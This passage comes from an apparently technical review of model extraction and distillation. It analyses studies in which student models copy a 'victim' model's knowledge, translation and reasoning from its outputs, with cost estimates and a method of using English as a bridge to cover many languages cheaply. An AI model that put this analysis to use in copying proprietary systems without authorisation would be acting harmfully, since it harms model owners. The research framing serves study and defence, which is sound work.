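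One finding suggests that training on another model's output can pass on rare facts, or at least rare mistakes. Models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer to an obscure question, except for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. When ERNIE 4.5 and one of four models from other companies were both wrong, their answers matched between 36% and 50% of the time. Li takes this as consistent with heavy training on other models' text. The evidence is only suggestive, because Llama 3.1 70B shared mistakes with a surprising number of models, and many of the comparisons rested on a few dozen questions or fewer.

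### Looking facts up

A student doesn't need to store facts that it can look up. With a search tool, it can retrieve a passage and find the answer there, which turns recall into a reading task that small students copy well. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes the right passage, Birch and colleagues' best student matched ChatGPT, although it was far smaller than the LLaMA students that trailed ChatGPT on Natural Questions.

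That result measures only how well the student reads a passage. In practice, the search has to find the right passage first, and a student that relies on a bad passage will repeat its mistakes. Still, search is most useful where small models are weakest. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which language models were unreliable at recalling less popular facts from memory, but looking the facts up succeeded.

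Search also gives a copier less reason to take facts from a victim. The GPTKB file from GPT-4o-mini is only 3.8 gigabytes, so a copier could put it in a search index and skip the training. But Wikidata is free and has 1.62 billion statements, 16 times as many as GPTKB, and people can check and correct them. A victim's answers would be worth collecting mainly for facts that public sources lack. GPTKB seems to contain some, since 63% of its subjects aren't in Wikidata, but those subjects include the invented ones, which the copier can't easily tell from the real ones.

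A search tool works best when the question names what to look up. A medical exam question may describe a patient's symptoms and ask for the next step in treatment without naming the disease, so the student needs some medical knowledge just to write a useful query. A question that compares two facts needs two searches. Some knowledge affects almost every word of an answer, so a student without it would have to search at every step.

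## Translation

In translation, the prompt supplies the meaning, as it does for a summary, but the student has to know both languages from memory. For example, the Finnish sentence "Juna lähti keskipäivällä" means "The train left at noon". "Juna" means "train", "lähti" means "left", and the ending "-llä" means "at", but none of these definitions are in the prompt. A student that knew no Finnish could copy a name or a number into its translation, but it would have to guess the rest.

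### What sixteen sentences can teach

The 16 sentences per language in the LoRD experiment can't have taught the student much vocabulary. Suppose a language has 100,000 words, and the $n$-th most common appears $1/n$ times as often as the first. The 10,000th most common word then has about one chance in 300 of appearing in 16 sentences of 24 words each, but would appear about 900 times in 4.5 million such sentences.

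Learning a word is a little like learning a fact, since knowing that "juna" means "train" doesn't help with the Finnish for "bridge". But a language is easier to learn from examples than a collection of facts is, because common words make up most of any text and the same grammar applies across sentences. A student that has seen the ending "-llä" on many nouns can probably interpret it on another. A handful of examples therefore helps mainly a student that already learned most of the vocabulary and grammar in pretraining.

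The direction of translation matters too. The LoRD student translated into English, which it already wrote well, so it only had to understand the other language. Translating out of English is usually harder because the student has to produce the foreign words with the right endings.

### Seven students of different sizes

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a larger student copies translation better. They trained seven of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, to translate German and Russian into English. The students improved steadily with size on German, but showed no clear improvement on Russian below 30 billion weights. Even the 30-billion-weight student scored lower on Russian than the 1.3-billion-weight student did on German.

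Liang and colleagues suggest that a student needs some basic knowledge of the task before it can learn from the victim, for example from pretraining on Russian text. This would explain why size made so little difference. Models in one family usually train on much the same text, so a larger OPT model would have had more capacity but seen hardly any more Russian. However, the experiment didn't vary the amount of Russian in pretraining, and German differs from Russian in other ways that could matter.

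One difference between translating German and Russian is the alphabet. German and English share most of their letters and many related words, such as "Wasser" and "water", and a student can usually copy German names unchanged but has to respell Russian ones. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may add to the problem. A tokenizer built mainly from English text tends to cut Russian words into short fragments, which the student must combine before it can translate them. A student could have this difficulty even if it had read a fair amount of Russian.

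Slavic grammar is a less likely cause. Czech is also a Slavic language, and the 8-billion-weight Llama student closed almost as much of the gap on Czech as on German. But Czech uses the Latin alphabet, and Llama is a different model with different pretraining, so this comparison doesn't rule out the alphabet or the tokenizer. If the victim was worse at Russian, the score a student could reach would be lower, but that wouldn't explain why larger students got no closer to that score.

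Lack of Russian in pretraining is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a poor tokenizer. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same model more Russian text before extraction, or by respelling the Russian sentences in Latin letters.

The results also undercut Liang and colleagues' conclusion that about 2.7 billion weights are enough to copy a commercial model's skill in one field. That may be true of German, but ten times as many weights weren't enough for Russian. In a separate comparison of five students, an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights did noticeably worse than the four others, including Microsoft's Phi-3, which has only 3.8 billion. A student's pretraining seems to matter more than its size.

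### Commercial translators in 2020

A large set of queries can make up for a lack of pretraining, at least for one pair of languages. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained student models to copy the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They describe no pretraining, so the students apparently started from random weights and learned both languages from the collected translations.

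For English to German, they sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection of training data. For Nepali to English, they used only Google, because the other services either didn't offer the pair or translated it badly. They sent it about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from the web.

The table gives English-to-German results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. The students' queries were more similar to the news test than to the TED talks.

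| Service | News: service | News: student | TED talks: service | TED talks: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

On Nepali, the student scored 22.0 and Google scored 22.1. The students also copied the services' mistakes. In a sentence about the photon, Systran translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German word for "son", and so did its student.

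Wallace and colleagues estimated the cost of the English–German data at $12,803 through Google's official interface and $6,000 through Bing's. Collecting translations automatically from a free public demo would have taken about 6,200 hours of computer time, which they priced at $10.

They also copied a German–English system of their own, so that they could vary one condition at a time:

| Student | BLEU |
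|---|---|
| Same design and source sentences as the victim | 34.4 |
| Different design | 34.2 |
| Source sentences from another field, three times as many | 33.9 |
| Both differences | 33.8 |
| Victim, for comparison | 34.6 |

The copier didn't need to know how the victim worked or what text it had trained on. With the same source sentences, a student learned faster from the victim's translations than the victim had learned from human ones. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler. A machine is more likely than a human translator to render a phrase the same way each time, which gives the student a more regular pattern to learn.

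The English–German result is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the public collection already contained human translations of the 4.5 million sentences. Someone could have trained a translator on those without querying any service. Wallace and colleagues trained one for a different test but don't report its BLEU score, so it is unclear how much the services' answers added. The Nepali result is stronger evidence because the best public system scored 15.1, seven points below the student. Google's answers therefore seem to have supplied knowledge that was missing from every public translator.

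### Small translators for languages with little text

More recent work uses a general-purpose language model to produce the translations. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate the English proceedings of the European Parliament into seven languages. After removing sentences in the wrong language and matching the rest to the English, they had between 2 and 2.4 million sentence pairs for each language. They wanted to improve translation for these languages rather than copy GPT-4o, but the training works the same way.

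The researchers trained a new model with 60 million weights for each language, using only GPT-4o's translations. They also fine-tuned three kinds of existing models on the same data. OPUS-MT is a set of free translators with about 190 million weights, NLLB is Meta's translator for about 200 languages (in a version with 1.3 billion weights), and Llama 3.2 is a general-purpose model with 3 billion.

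The scores are for translation out of English on a separate public test. They use ChrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets some credit. The arrows show the change after fine-tuning.

| Language | New model | OPUS-MT | NLLB | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 53.0 | 55.0 → 55.7 | 52.1 → 56.3 | 29.3 → 49.9 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 51.1 | 41.6 → 52.1 | 49.9 → 51.8 | 26.6 → 47.0 |
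| Icelandic | 49.9 | 52.0 → 53.8 | 48.0 → 52.9 | 22.7 → 46.1 |
| Georgian | 49.5 | 42.7 → 50.2 | 48.3 → 52.8 | 13.2 → 25.1 |
| Macedonian | 57.7 | 64.5 → 62.0 | 60.1 → 62.3 | 26.6 → 55.6 |
| Somali | 45.1 | 44.2 → 46.4 | 45.9 → 46.1 | 22.8 → 42.3 |
| Ukrainian | 51.7 | 60.1 → 57.0 | 54.4 → 57.1 | 30.2 → 49.7 |

The new models are the clearest evidence that a large query set can supply missing language knowledge. They started with no Basque or Gaelic, yet scored higher than the original NLLB on four of the seven languages. The results don't show how close they came to GPT-4o, because it translated only 100 of the test sentences per language in a pilot. The number of translations a student needs is also unclear. Sixteen are too few to teach a language and two million are enough for a usable translator, but de Gibert and colleagues didn't test amounts in between.

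Fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 20 points on average, but some of that gain may come from learning the format, as in the LoRD experiment. Llama still scored below the new models on every language, though it had 50 times as many weights. It was also the only model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

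Llama scored 25.1 on Georgian, by far its worst language, while the new model scored 49.5. Both trained on the same translations, which must therefore have contained enough Georgian for a much better result. The mismatch that de Gibert and colleagues blame, between general-purpose models and translation, doesn't explain why Llama did so much worse on Georgian than on Basque. Georgian has its own alphabet, and all the fine-tuned models kept their original tokenizers, so part of the reason may be that Llama's tokenizer splits Georgian words into many small pieces.

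Models with only 60 million weights learned to translate into Ukrainian and Macedonian, which, like Russian, are Slavic languages with Cyrillic alphabets. The translation direction and the scores differ from the OPT experiment, but this result makes small size and Slavic grammar even less likely to be the main reasons the OPT students struggled with Russian. Too little Russian in pretraining and an unsuitable tokenizer remain possible causes, and the Georgian result suggests that more examples don't always make up for a poor starting point.

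### How good the translations have to be

Some of the training data was poor. A native speaker rated about 40 of 100 Georgian sentences as unacceptable. Instead of translating the English text, GPT-4o also sometimes wrote a remark in the target language about having training data up to October 2023. The researchers removed these lines, about 9,000 in Georgian and 4,000 in Ukrainian.

De Gibert and colleagues conclude that student models tolerate more noise when a language has little text, and that the noisiest data brought the largest gains. The first claim is reasonable, since OPUS-MT and NLLB both improved on Georgian. The second fits the results for OPUS-MT, which gained most on Gaelic and Georgian, but not those for the other models. NLLB gained most on Icelandic, and Llama gained most on Macedonian, where the translations were among the best.

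For Somali, the new model, OPUS-MT and NLLB all ended at 45 or 46, and NLLB's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Errors in GPT-4o's Somali may have limited all three, because a student can't learn a word correctly from a victim that keeps getting it wrong. *TopXGen* (2025), another method for training small translators on generated text, likewise requires a generator that already handles the language well. De Gibert and colleagues chose their seven languages partly because GPT-4o could translate them, so the gains may not extend to languages it translates poorly.

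OPUS-MT already translated Macedonian and Ukrainian well, but it became worse at both. The researchers think it overfitted to GPT-4o's translations. The subject matter may also have contributed, since training on two million sentences of parliamentary debate could bias a general translator towards formal speech.

Mixing in other text seems to help. When they trained new models on GPT-4o's translations together with sentence pairs from the web, the scores were higher than with either source alone:

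| Language | GPT-4o's translations | Web text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| Icelandic | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| Macedonian | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.9 |

When trained on both sources, the 60-million-weight models scored within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned NLLB on Basque and slightly above it on the other two languages. The web text alone gave better results than GPT-4o's translations alone, particularly for Macedonian, so a copier gains least from the victim where good text already exists. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports encouraging early results from small models trained on machine-translated text, but calls for larger studies that check the quality of the language.

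### From one language pair to a hundred languages

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, object that one language pair is only a small part of a translation service. Such services support over 100 languages, so a copier would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair, and would need real sentences in each language to send. They argue that at that scale, building a translator would be easier than copying one.

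The objection is right that Wallace and colleagues trained separate students for two language pairs, and none of those students could replace Google Translate. But the figure of 5,000 is based on the copier collecting every pair separately, which isn't necessary.

De Gibert and colleagues avoided this by using English as a bridge. The parliamentary proceedings already existed in Finnish, for example, so they could match each Finnish sentence to GPT-4o's Somali translation of the same English sentence. Seven sets of translations produced 147 additional language pairs without more queries. Fine-tuning on the matched sentences raised OPUS-MT's score from 26.3 to 41.1 on Finnish to Somali, and from 15.9 to 37.5 in the other direction.

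A copier could therefore have the victim translate one collection of English sentences into each of 100 languages. The same pairs could also be used to train the copy to translate into English, with the victim's translations as the input. At the $12,803 per collection that Wallace and colleagues calculated for Google, 100 translated collections would cost about $1.3 million, compared with $64 million for 5,000. These figures use 2020 prices and exclude the cost of training.

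The bridge reduces quality. A new model trained on the matched sentences scored 38.7 from Finnish to Somali, compared with 45.1 from English to Somali. If the copier matched two machine-translated languages, such as Somali and Georgian, both sides would contain the victim's errors.

Raff and colleagues also point out that anyone who copies a translation service runs legal risks and may struggle to keep up with the original. Their advice to build a translator from scratch makes most sense for languages such as German, which have millions of public human translations. It makes less sense for Nepali, where the best public system scored seven points below Google and the copy nearly matched Google.

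## Reasoning and code

Translating a new sentence often requires words that no earlier sentence contained, but someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers they have never seen together. A student model that learns such a procedure from the victim's answers can use it on problems the copier never sent. The procedure is much easier to learn if the victim writes out its working.

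### One multiplication with and without steps

Suppose a copier asks for 47 × 36. The victim might return only "1,692", or it might write a reasoning trace first:

- 36 = 30 + 6
- 47 × 30 = 1,410
- 47 × 6 = 282
- 1,410 + 282 = 1,692

There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply, and a bare answer gives the student the product of one pair. Each of the two multiplications in the trace involves a two-digit number and a single digit, ignoring a final zero, and there are only 810 of those. If the victim also splits 47 into 40 and 7, the only products the student needs are the 81 in the times table. It must also learn to split numbers and add the parts, but every example gives it practice at both.

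The training loss shows the same difference. If $r$ is the trace and $a$ the final answer to the prompt $x$, the loss for one example has two parts:

$$-\log P_\theta(r,a\mid x)=-\log P_\theta(r\mid x)-\log P_\theta(a\mid x,r)$$

When the student trains on answers that include the working, every token of the working is a training target. The student then predicts the final answer with the working already in its context, so it only has to repeat the last result. When it trains on a bare answer $a$ to a question $x$, the loss is just $-\log P_\theta(a\mid x)$, and the student has to produce the answer without any intermediate steps. Writing out the working also helps the student solve new problems, because it can use each intermediate result in the next step.

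This fits Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which Model Leeching, the method that trains on answers alone, scored lowest on arithmetic word problems.

Long traces also give a student more chances to make a mistake. A student that gets each step right 98% of the time completes four steps without a mistake 92% of the time, but a hundred steps only 13% of the time. A long solution therefore helps only a student that rarely makes mistakes or can find and correct them.

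### A thousand traces and a strong student

In early 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a student model could learn from only 1,000 examples.

The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. To choose the final 1,000, they removed most questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, could already solve. They then picked questions from 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. The student was the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and training it took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

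The table compares it with other students of the same size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American school competition, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
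| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1 distilled | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 itself | | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

s1 raised the student's AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0, closing 70% of the gap to Gemini, which scored 60.0. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its working raised its score to 56.7. These figures are rough, because the rise from 26.7 to 50.0 came from solving 15 problems instead of 8. The MATH500 result is more reliable, and there the first 1,000 traces brought most of the improvement that any student in the table achieved.

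DeepSeek's distilled model, which also started from a Qwen model, shows what a much larger training set can add, although its teacher was also stronger. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct performs about as well as that starting model, the distilled model closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH500 and 58% on GPQA. The lower share on GPQA fits the idea that models learn methods from traces better than they learn scientific facts, but three tests are too few to establish that.

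An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the training traces in s1 to be correct, so the student wasn't learning from correct answers alone. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. The choice of questions mattered more. A student trained on 1,000 random questions from the collection scored 36.7 on AIME, compared with 50.0 for the chosen set. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, but with 30 problems the test was too small to show whether the larger set was better. *LIMO* (2025), subtitled "Less is More for Reasoning", also argued for small training sets that year.

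### What changed after 2023

Results from 2025 show that imitation can produce large gains on difficult tests. This contradicts the more pessimistic readings of Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study, but fits its conclusions that narrow skills are easier to copy and that a stronger base model helps more than extra imitation data.

The stronger base model probably accounts for much of the difference. Before s1's training, its student already solved 84% of MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues compare their result to LIMA's and suggest that the 1,000 traces only activated an ability the student already had from pretraining. The small number of traces and their many mistakes support this. But asking the untrained model more often wasn't enough to bring out this ability, since its most common answer from up to 64 attempts was still less accurate than s1's.

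Other experiments gave different students the same traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 48.9% on five maths tests, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.2%. The solutions may have been closer to the Qwen student's own style because another Qwen model wrote them, but that student probably also began with a large lead. In *MIND*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both models on MATH500 before any such training. Qwen scored 77.2% and Llama scored 46.0%. Ordinary training on written solutions raised these scores only to 77.4% and 52.6%.

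None of these studies trained a model from 2023 on s1's traces, so it is unknown how much the base model and the traces each contributed.

### Small students and long solutions

A student model can learn less from a stronger teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues trained ten students on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and made two comparisons. The first compared long traces written by QwQ, which included second thoughts and alternative approaches, with short ones written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The second compared Qwen2.5 teachers with 3 billion and 72 billion weights. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

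| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Smaller teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
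| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between teacher and student a capacity gap. The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Li, Yue and colleagues say that students with up to 3 billion weights don't consistently benefit from a larger teacher, but both students with 3 billion weights scored slightly higher with the larger teacher.

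Some of the differences depend on very few problems. AIME counts for a fifth of the average, so each of its 30 problems is worth two thirds of a point. Two problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between short and long traces for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student.

In one example, a student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never stopped. Training on long traces also most changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "But". A small student may therefore learn to write like a model that checks its work without getting better at finding mistakes, much as Gudibande and colleagues' student models copied ChatGPT's confident tone without its accuracy.

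Lack of knowledge may be part of the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for maths showed a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students know too little about the subject to follow a strong teacher. If a trace uses a theorem without explaining it, the student must already know the theorem.

The researchers also mixed one long trace with every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on this mix scored 45.9, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

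### Adding the score before training

None of these comparisons include the students' scores before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment with the six Qwen students and included those scores. In most cases, the student scored lower after training than before, so the better teacher was often the one that lowered the student's score less.

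Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a problem with the test of mixed traces. Because of different settings, the students trained on mixtures had received only a tenth as many weight updates as the others. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter student equally few updates on the larger teacher's solutions alone, it did at least as well on MATH500 as it did when trained on a mixture of the two teachers' solutions. Fewer updates also did less damage in general.

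A large difference in the training problems may explain why this training hurt Qwen students while s1's training helped one so much. Li, Yue and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers had solved. One of those teachers had just 3 billion weights, so this removed many of the harder problems. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the problems that the student could already solve. A capable student has little to learn from easy problems, and copying another model's solutions to them may weaken what it learned in earlier training. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

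Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks with more to learn. They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers scored on average at least 30 points higher than the students. Each teacher's training set included every problem it had solved, between 49 and 150 per task. Averaging the published scores for the 15 tasks gives these results:

| Student | Before | 14-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
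|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The gains are approximate because the scores before training cover all the problems, while the scores after training cover only the 40% held back for testing. Still, they are large for so few examples. In one task, people swap five objects several times, and the model has to work out who ends up with a particular object. The smallest student got 16% right before training, slightly worse than guessing. After training on 132 solutions from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, it got 99% of new problems right. The student only has to repeat one simple step, recording who holds what after each swap.

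Other procedures were harder to learn. With seven objects, the same student reached only 39% with the smaller teacher and 56% with the larger one. On completing a sequence of brackets, its score rose from 0% to between 5% and 12%, depending on the teacher.

On average, only the smallest student did better with the smaller teacher, and none did better with short traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues also checked individual tasks for signs of a capacity gap, in which the weaker teacher produces better small students but loses this advantage with larger ones. Among tasks where training clearly helped, they found this pattern in 8 of 11 when comparing teacher sizes, but in only 2 of 10 when comparing trace lengths.

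They conclude that the capacity gap doesn't consistently dominate. That is right for trace length, but a gap still appeared in most cases (8 out of 11). To check whether the results were due to chance, they repeated four tasks with three different random starting points and found no consistent gap. However, they chose two tasks where no gap had appeared and two where training had hardly helped, so the repetition doesn't show whether the eight gaps were real.

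The researchers advise using the stronger teacher if the teachers differ substantially. This advice rests mainly on two tasks, the bracket task and sorting words alphabetically. On both, the stronger teacher solved more problems, so it supplied more training examples. When the researchers gave both teachers' students the same problems, the average difference between students on the bracket task fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. The stronger teacher's main advantage was solving more problems, and its explanations were not much better to learn from.

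### Continuing a solution from the middle

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether a small model can use a correct solution before any training on it. They gave Qwen3 models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution and had them write the rest. Each model made four attempts from each point on 1,000 solutions. *Beyond Imitation* calls the share of correct completions "prefix recovery".

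Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning the smallest model rarely solved the problem, and half were "robust", meaning it usually did. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

| Model | All solutions | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0 | 94.0 | 48.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5 | 98.4 | 72.5 |
| 4 billion | 91.9 | 99.1 | 84.8 |

The smallest model failed on about half of its attempts at fragile solutions, even though everything it had been given was correct. It needed a long start to do well. The gap between robust and fragile solutions fell from 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution to 23 after three quarters.

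The figures may overstate how much of this is due to the solutions themselves. A larger model would solve more of these problems without any help, and the results don't include a score with none of the solution shown. Together, the smallest model's success rate on the whole problem and the length of the solution explained 60% of the variation in recovery. Because the groups were chosen by the smallest model's performance, the difference between them is also likely to shrink for any other model.

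A model may also fail to continue for more than one reason. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes cases where a small model doesn't notice and revise a bad line of reasoning from cases where it lacks information that no amount of reasoning would supply. Traces that include corrections might help a student with the first problem, but a student with the second would first need the missing knowledge.

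Li, Guo and colleagues also trained students with reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. This needs the teacher's full probabilities, so it mainly suits authorised distillation. Each student's teacher was the next larger Qwen3 model. The maths students trained on school-level word problems and were tested on competition problems from OlympiadBench. The code students trained on 120 short programming exercises and were tested on HumanEval.

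| Student | OlympiadBench before | After | HumanEval before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.2 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 36.8 | 39.4 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| 4 billion | 48.0 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| 8 billion | 49.9 | 48.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 |

The gains were smaller for larger students, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to these students already being able to follow most solutions. But training updated all the weights in the two smaller students and only LoRA's small set of extra weights in the two larger ones, which could also have reduced the larger students' gains. Each result comes from a single training run.

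The two 2026 studies disagree about how much a mismatch between teacher and student matters. Li, Guo and colleagues treat it as the main reason small students learn less from correct solutions, and recommend measuring recovery before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a weaker or briefer teacher was not reliably better for small students.

Both could be right, because they measured different things. Recovery is measured before training, and a student that can't continue a solution then may learn to do so from examples, as the smallest student did with the five swapped objects. Li, Guo and colleagues did compare training methods on the two groups, and on a separate maths test reverse KL beat plain training by 15.8 points with fragile solutions and by 8.8 with the others. That suggests plain training makes poor use of fragile solutions, but not that the student would do better without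 them. A better test would train one student on fragile solutions and another on robust ones, then compare both with the untrained model.

### Code

Programs combine procedures with facts. A function that finds the second-largest number in a list needs a procedure and a few basic commands that any model trained on code has seen many times. A program that resizes a photo with the Python image library Pillow also needs to know that the command is called `resize` and takes the width and height as a pair. Neither detail follows from logic, and learning them doesn't teach a model the commands of another library.

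Coverage therefore matters for facts about libraries, as it does for other facts. Popular libraries appear in a lot of public code, so a student is more likely to have gaps in its knowledge of rare libraries, private libraries and recent versions. Copiers can also make up for a gap by putting the library's documentation in the prompt.

Mistakes in code are also easier for a copier to detect than mistakes in factual answers. A program with a wrong command name usually stops with an error message, whereas a wrong date looks just like a correct one. The copier can run the victim's programs against tests and discard those that fail. Passing a few tests doesn't prove a program correct, but testing removes many mistakes with little effort.

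*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) examined whether particular coding skills could feasibly be copied. That same year, Gudibande and colleagues found that training on broad data did not improve their student models' programming. The LoRD student copied text-to-SQL, another narrow coding skill, well on one dataset and poorly on another.

More recent evidence suggests that small students can get better at writing short programs with little data. After training on 120 exercises, Li, Guo and colleagues' smallest student solved six more of HumanEval's 164 problems than before. The other three students solved four, three and one more. These gains are small, and the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. HumanEval's problems also require only short, self-contained functions, so they test procedure much more than knowledge of libraries.

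A copier can choose a student that can already use many libraries. *Z1* (2025) describes a model trained on 107,000 reasoning traces about code, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already specialised for programming. Such a student mainly has to learn from the traces how to plan and check a program. The same traces would probably help a general model less if it couldn't already use the commands in them.

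Tool use is harder to copy from collected answers alone. A model that uses tools might run a program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. The victim's trace shows how the victim responded to its own mistakes, but the student will make different mistakes and get error messages that aren't in the trace. One response is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text the student wrote. Li, Guo and colleagues list tool use among the settings where their findings still need testing.

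### Beyond the kind of problem in the training set

A procedure is most valuable to a copier if it also helps with other kinds of problem. Cui and colleagues tested this with three students and a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B. The table shows how the students did after ordinary distillation on written solutions, the baseline for the researchers' own method. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA has questions whose reasoning steps aren't stated.

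| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.2 → 77.4 | 46.0 → 52.6 | 50.4 → 49.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.4 → 94.8 | 83.9 → 87.0 | 72.8 → 73.9 |
| SVAMP | 90.3 → 93.0 | 87.0 → 87.7 | 79.3 → 78.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5 → 83.2 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 74.2 → 73.5 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7 → 67.3 | 70.7 → 71.1 | 58.1 → 56.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 → 27.5 | 21.7 → 19.7 | 24.8 → 23.0 |

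The two larger students improved on all three maths tests, while the smallest improved on only one. Outside maths, most scores fell slightly. All three students did worse on GPQA, but only by about four to six of its 198 questions. Two of them had started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had little ability to lose.

Cui and colleagues' own method trains the student on several solutions to each problem, written in different styles, and gives more weight to the ones that best suit the student at that point in training. Training on 497 maths problems this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, from 30.3 to 41.1. That would be a striking transfer from maths to science, but it needs independent confirmation because the same team developed the method and ran the baselines it beat.

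The GPQA gain in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, from 49.0 to 56.6, is less surprising than it appears, because their 1,000 training questions included some in biology, physics and other sciences. Their student was also much larger than Cui and colleagues' and could already answer almost half of the GPQA questions. Within maths, training on school-level exercises improved the results of Li, Guo and colleagues' smallest student on competition problems.

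A student can get worse even at the kind of problem it was trained on. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students on a task that involves counting the objects in a list. A 7-billion-parameter student got 82% right before training and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher. All four teachers scored at least 89%, and the training examples contained only correct answers.

A lower score on GPQA is harder to interpret than one on a counting task. GPQA questions require both scientific knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so the student may have lost some of that knowledge or become worse at reasoning. The score may also have dropped only because the student presents its answers differently.

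## Experiments that separate skills from facts

On most benchmarks, including GPQA, a change in score can come from knowledge, reasoning or both. Researchers can't tell which by inspecting the student, because nobody has a full list of what a pretrained model knows.

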